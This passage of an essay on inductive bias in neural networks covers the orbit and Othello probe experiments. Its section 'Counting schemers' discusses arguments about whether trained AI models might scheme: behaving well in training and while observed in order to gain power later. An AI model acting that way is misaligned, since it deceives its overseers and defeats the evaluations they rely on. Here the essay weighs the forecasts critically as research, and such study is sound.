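The worst-case standard may seem too strict, since few scientific explanations hold under all conditions. Dziugaite and colleagues agree that a useful theory has a limited scope. They illustrate this with the support vector machine, an older method that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. For p features and n examples, any linear boundary that fits the data has an error of at most roughly p/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten features and 10,000 examples, this bound is enough to explain why the method works, and the preference for wide margins is irrelevant. With a million features, the bound explains nothing, but the preference for wide margins may explain the method's success if the classes are far enough apart.

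At the other extreme, a score on held-out examples predicts future in-distribution error very accurately but does not explain it. Dziugaite and colleagues want theories between these extremes, which use some facts about the data and the training algorithm but do not depend on every detail of the trained network.

The philosophers Spelda and Stritecky reach a similar view by a different argument in *Why and How to Construct an Epistemic Justification of Machine Learning?* They argue that what counts as simple depends on facts about the domain, so simplicity can't justify generalizations everywhere. Defending it as a universal guide would require evidence from domains that nobody has examined. Following the philosopher John Norton, they recommend justifying each generalization by facts about its own domain. The fourth test is therefore fairer if researchers first state which tasks and networks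 an explanation should cover. But all these comparisons concern accuracy on inputs from the training source, so a measure that passed them all could still fail to predict which of two rules a network would follow on inputs from other sources.

### Planets without Newton

Researchers can measure a network's bias more directly by giving it new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions on held-out sequences were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. Kepler's geometric description of orbits and Newton's theory of forces can both produce such predictions, so the score didn't show whether the network had learned anything like Newton's theory.

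The researchers made 100 small artificial datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tuned the network on each dataset and compared its extrapolations with those of a model that received these quantities directly. The extrapolations matched poorly, and the network often gave different answers for orbits in similar states, as well as similar answers for orbits in very different states.

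The researchers also trained the model to predict the force of gravity, which should be proportional to m₁m₂/r², and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of simulated solar systems gave five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they applied the same search to the model that received the masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law.

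They used a similar probe on the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned networks on a few games, and checked whether the networks gave the same answer for two games that ended in the same position. The networks chose legal moves about 90% of the time but often failed this test. They tended to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves, since predicting a legal move requires only knowing which moves are allowed.

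The probe passes the first two tests. Its labels were random, so it measures a bias without using performance on any real task. Networks with better scores also did better on new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces. But a poor score for Newtonian mechanics doesn't explain why the network lacks that bias. Explaining it would require finding a cause and changing it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the gap for the orbits to how the network represented positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token with a random starting representation. At the start of training, the representations of neighboring positions were therefore no more alike than those of distant ones. Even after training, a linear readout recovered the positions with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came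 out as four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions this badly can't calculate distances accurately, let alone forces that depend on them.

Liu and colleagues gave the network ordinary numbers instead of tokens. Small errors then built up as it predicted one position after another, so they added noise to the positions it saw in training, which made it more robust. With these changes, the transformer learned to continue an orbit by fitting an ellipse to its past positions, as Kepler might have done. To get Newton's method, they shortened the stretch of the past that the network could use. In Newtonian mechanics, the next position follows approximately from the last two:

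r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here a(t) is the acceleration due to gravity at the current position. The network developed internal representations of the force when the window was short, but fitted ellipses when the window was long.

The length of the window is a good example of a bias that explains the gap, because researchers can state it without mentioning Kepler or Newton, there was reason in advance to expect it to matter, and changing it changed what the network learned. In principle, two positions a known time apart still determine the whole ellipse if the strength of the sun's pull is fixed, so the short window favored Newton's method without making Kepler's impossible. The example is narrow, though, because the researchers already knew the law they hoped to find, and a representation of force inside a network doesn't guarantee that the network will use Newton's laws on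 a new task.

### Counting schemers

Unmeasured biases are most misleading when people use them to forecast the behavior of systems that don't exist yet. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examined whether advanced AI systems might behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, and put the subjective probability at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, trained by the usual methods and aware of its situation.

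One argument Carlsmith considered is a counting argument. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. A model that gets high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training serves nearly all of them. So there are "more" schemers, and we should expect training to produce one, other things being equal. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, in which the many ways scheming could arise are reason only to give it significant weight.

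Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks can't generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the examples is

19,999^99,999,008

Almost all of these functions get nearly every other sum wrong, yet real networks generalize to new sums, so training doesn't pick functions with equal probability. Belrose and Pope trace the mistake of assuming it does to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to outcomes when we know no reason to favor any of them. The answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If we treat every orientation of a die as equally likely, we give resting on a corner the same probability as resting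 on a face, but a die never balances on a corner. If we instead divide the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of 50%.

This is a strong objection to the strict counting argument. A count can serve as a forecast only if training is about equally likely to produce each thing counted, and nobody has shown that for goals. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks have separate goals to count. They think a goal is usually a convenient description of a pattern of behavior. Counting parameter settings has a better basis because researchers can draw them at random, but even those counts predict only part of what trained networks do.

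The objection is much weaker as evidence that scheming won't happen. Success at addition shows that training favors functions that work on new examples of the same task. A schemer would also do well on such examples, because it behaves well until it has a chance to gain power. It would differ from a model that isn't scheming only off-distribution, so good test scores don't distinguish the two.

Carlsmith discusses an argument that training may favor schemers because they can have very simple goals, while a model that doesn't scheme needs a more specific goal. Belrose and Pope object that if "simple" means having a short description in an efficient language, then it is just another word for "likely", which is the same problem Ebtekar and colleagues describe. But Belrose and Pope also argue that the known biases of networks count against scheming. Networks favor low-frequency functions, whose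 outputs change little when their inputs do, and a schemer would have to change its behavior drastically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. They add that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning about when to scheme hard to implement.

So appeals to simple goals and to smooth functions support opposite forecasts, and neither passes the first test. Carlsmith's argument would need a measure of how complex a goal is inside a trained network. The argument from low frequencies would need a measure of frequency that makes sense for text, where small changes often have large effects. A language model has to change its answer completely when someone adds "not" to a question, and models learn to do this. Researchers could try to measure the outcome directly by training many models and counting the schemers, but this would be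 difficult because a schemer would try to behave well whenever it thought they were looking.

### When the term explains

Saying that a network generalized a certain way "because of its inductive bias" merely relabels the behavior if the speaker can't describe the bias apart from that behavior. The same is true of "because that function is simpler" when the only evidence of its simplicity is that the network learned it. These statements rule out the training data as the whole explanation, but they don't help predict the next case.

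Other claims about inductive bias could explain the gap. "Networks favor low-frequency functions, so they are unlikely to scheme" and "schemers can have simpler goals" both refer to a definite property. They are useful as hypotheses because someone could measure that property and prove them wrong. Until someone does, they give little reason to prefer one forecast to another. Most claims about simplicity in large language models are still untested hypotheses like these, including many based on good experiments with small networks.

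"Inductive bias" explains a network's behavior when the term refers to something that researchers have measured or set in advance and then changed, with the result they expected. The rising penalty on powers of x, the scale of the starting weights in small networks, and the length of the window in the orbit experiments all meet this standard, but only for the systems tested. In such cases the word "bias" is almost unnecessary. For example, "The network learned to use forces because it could see only the recent past" is a complete explanation.
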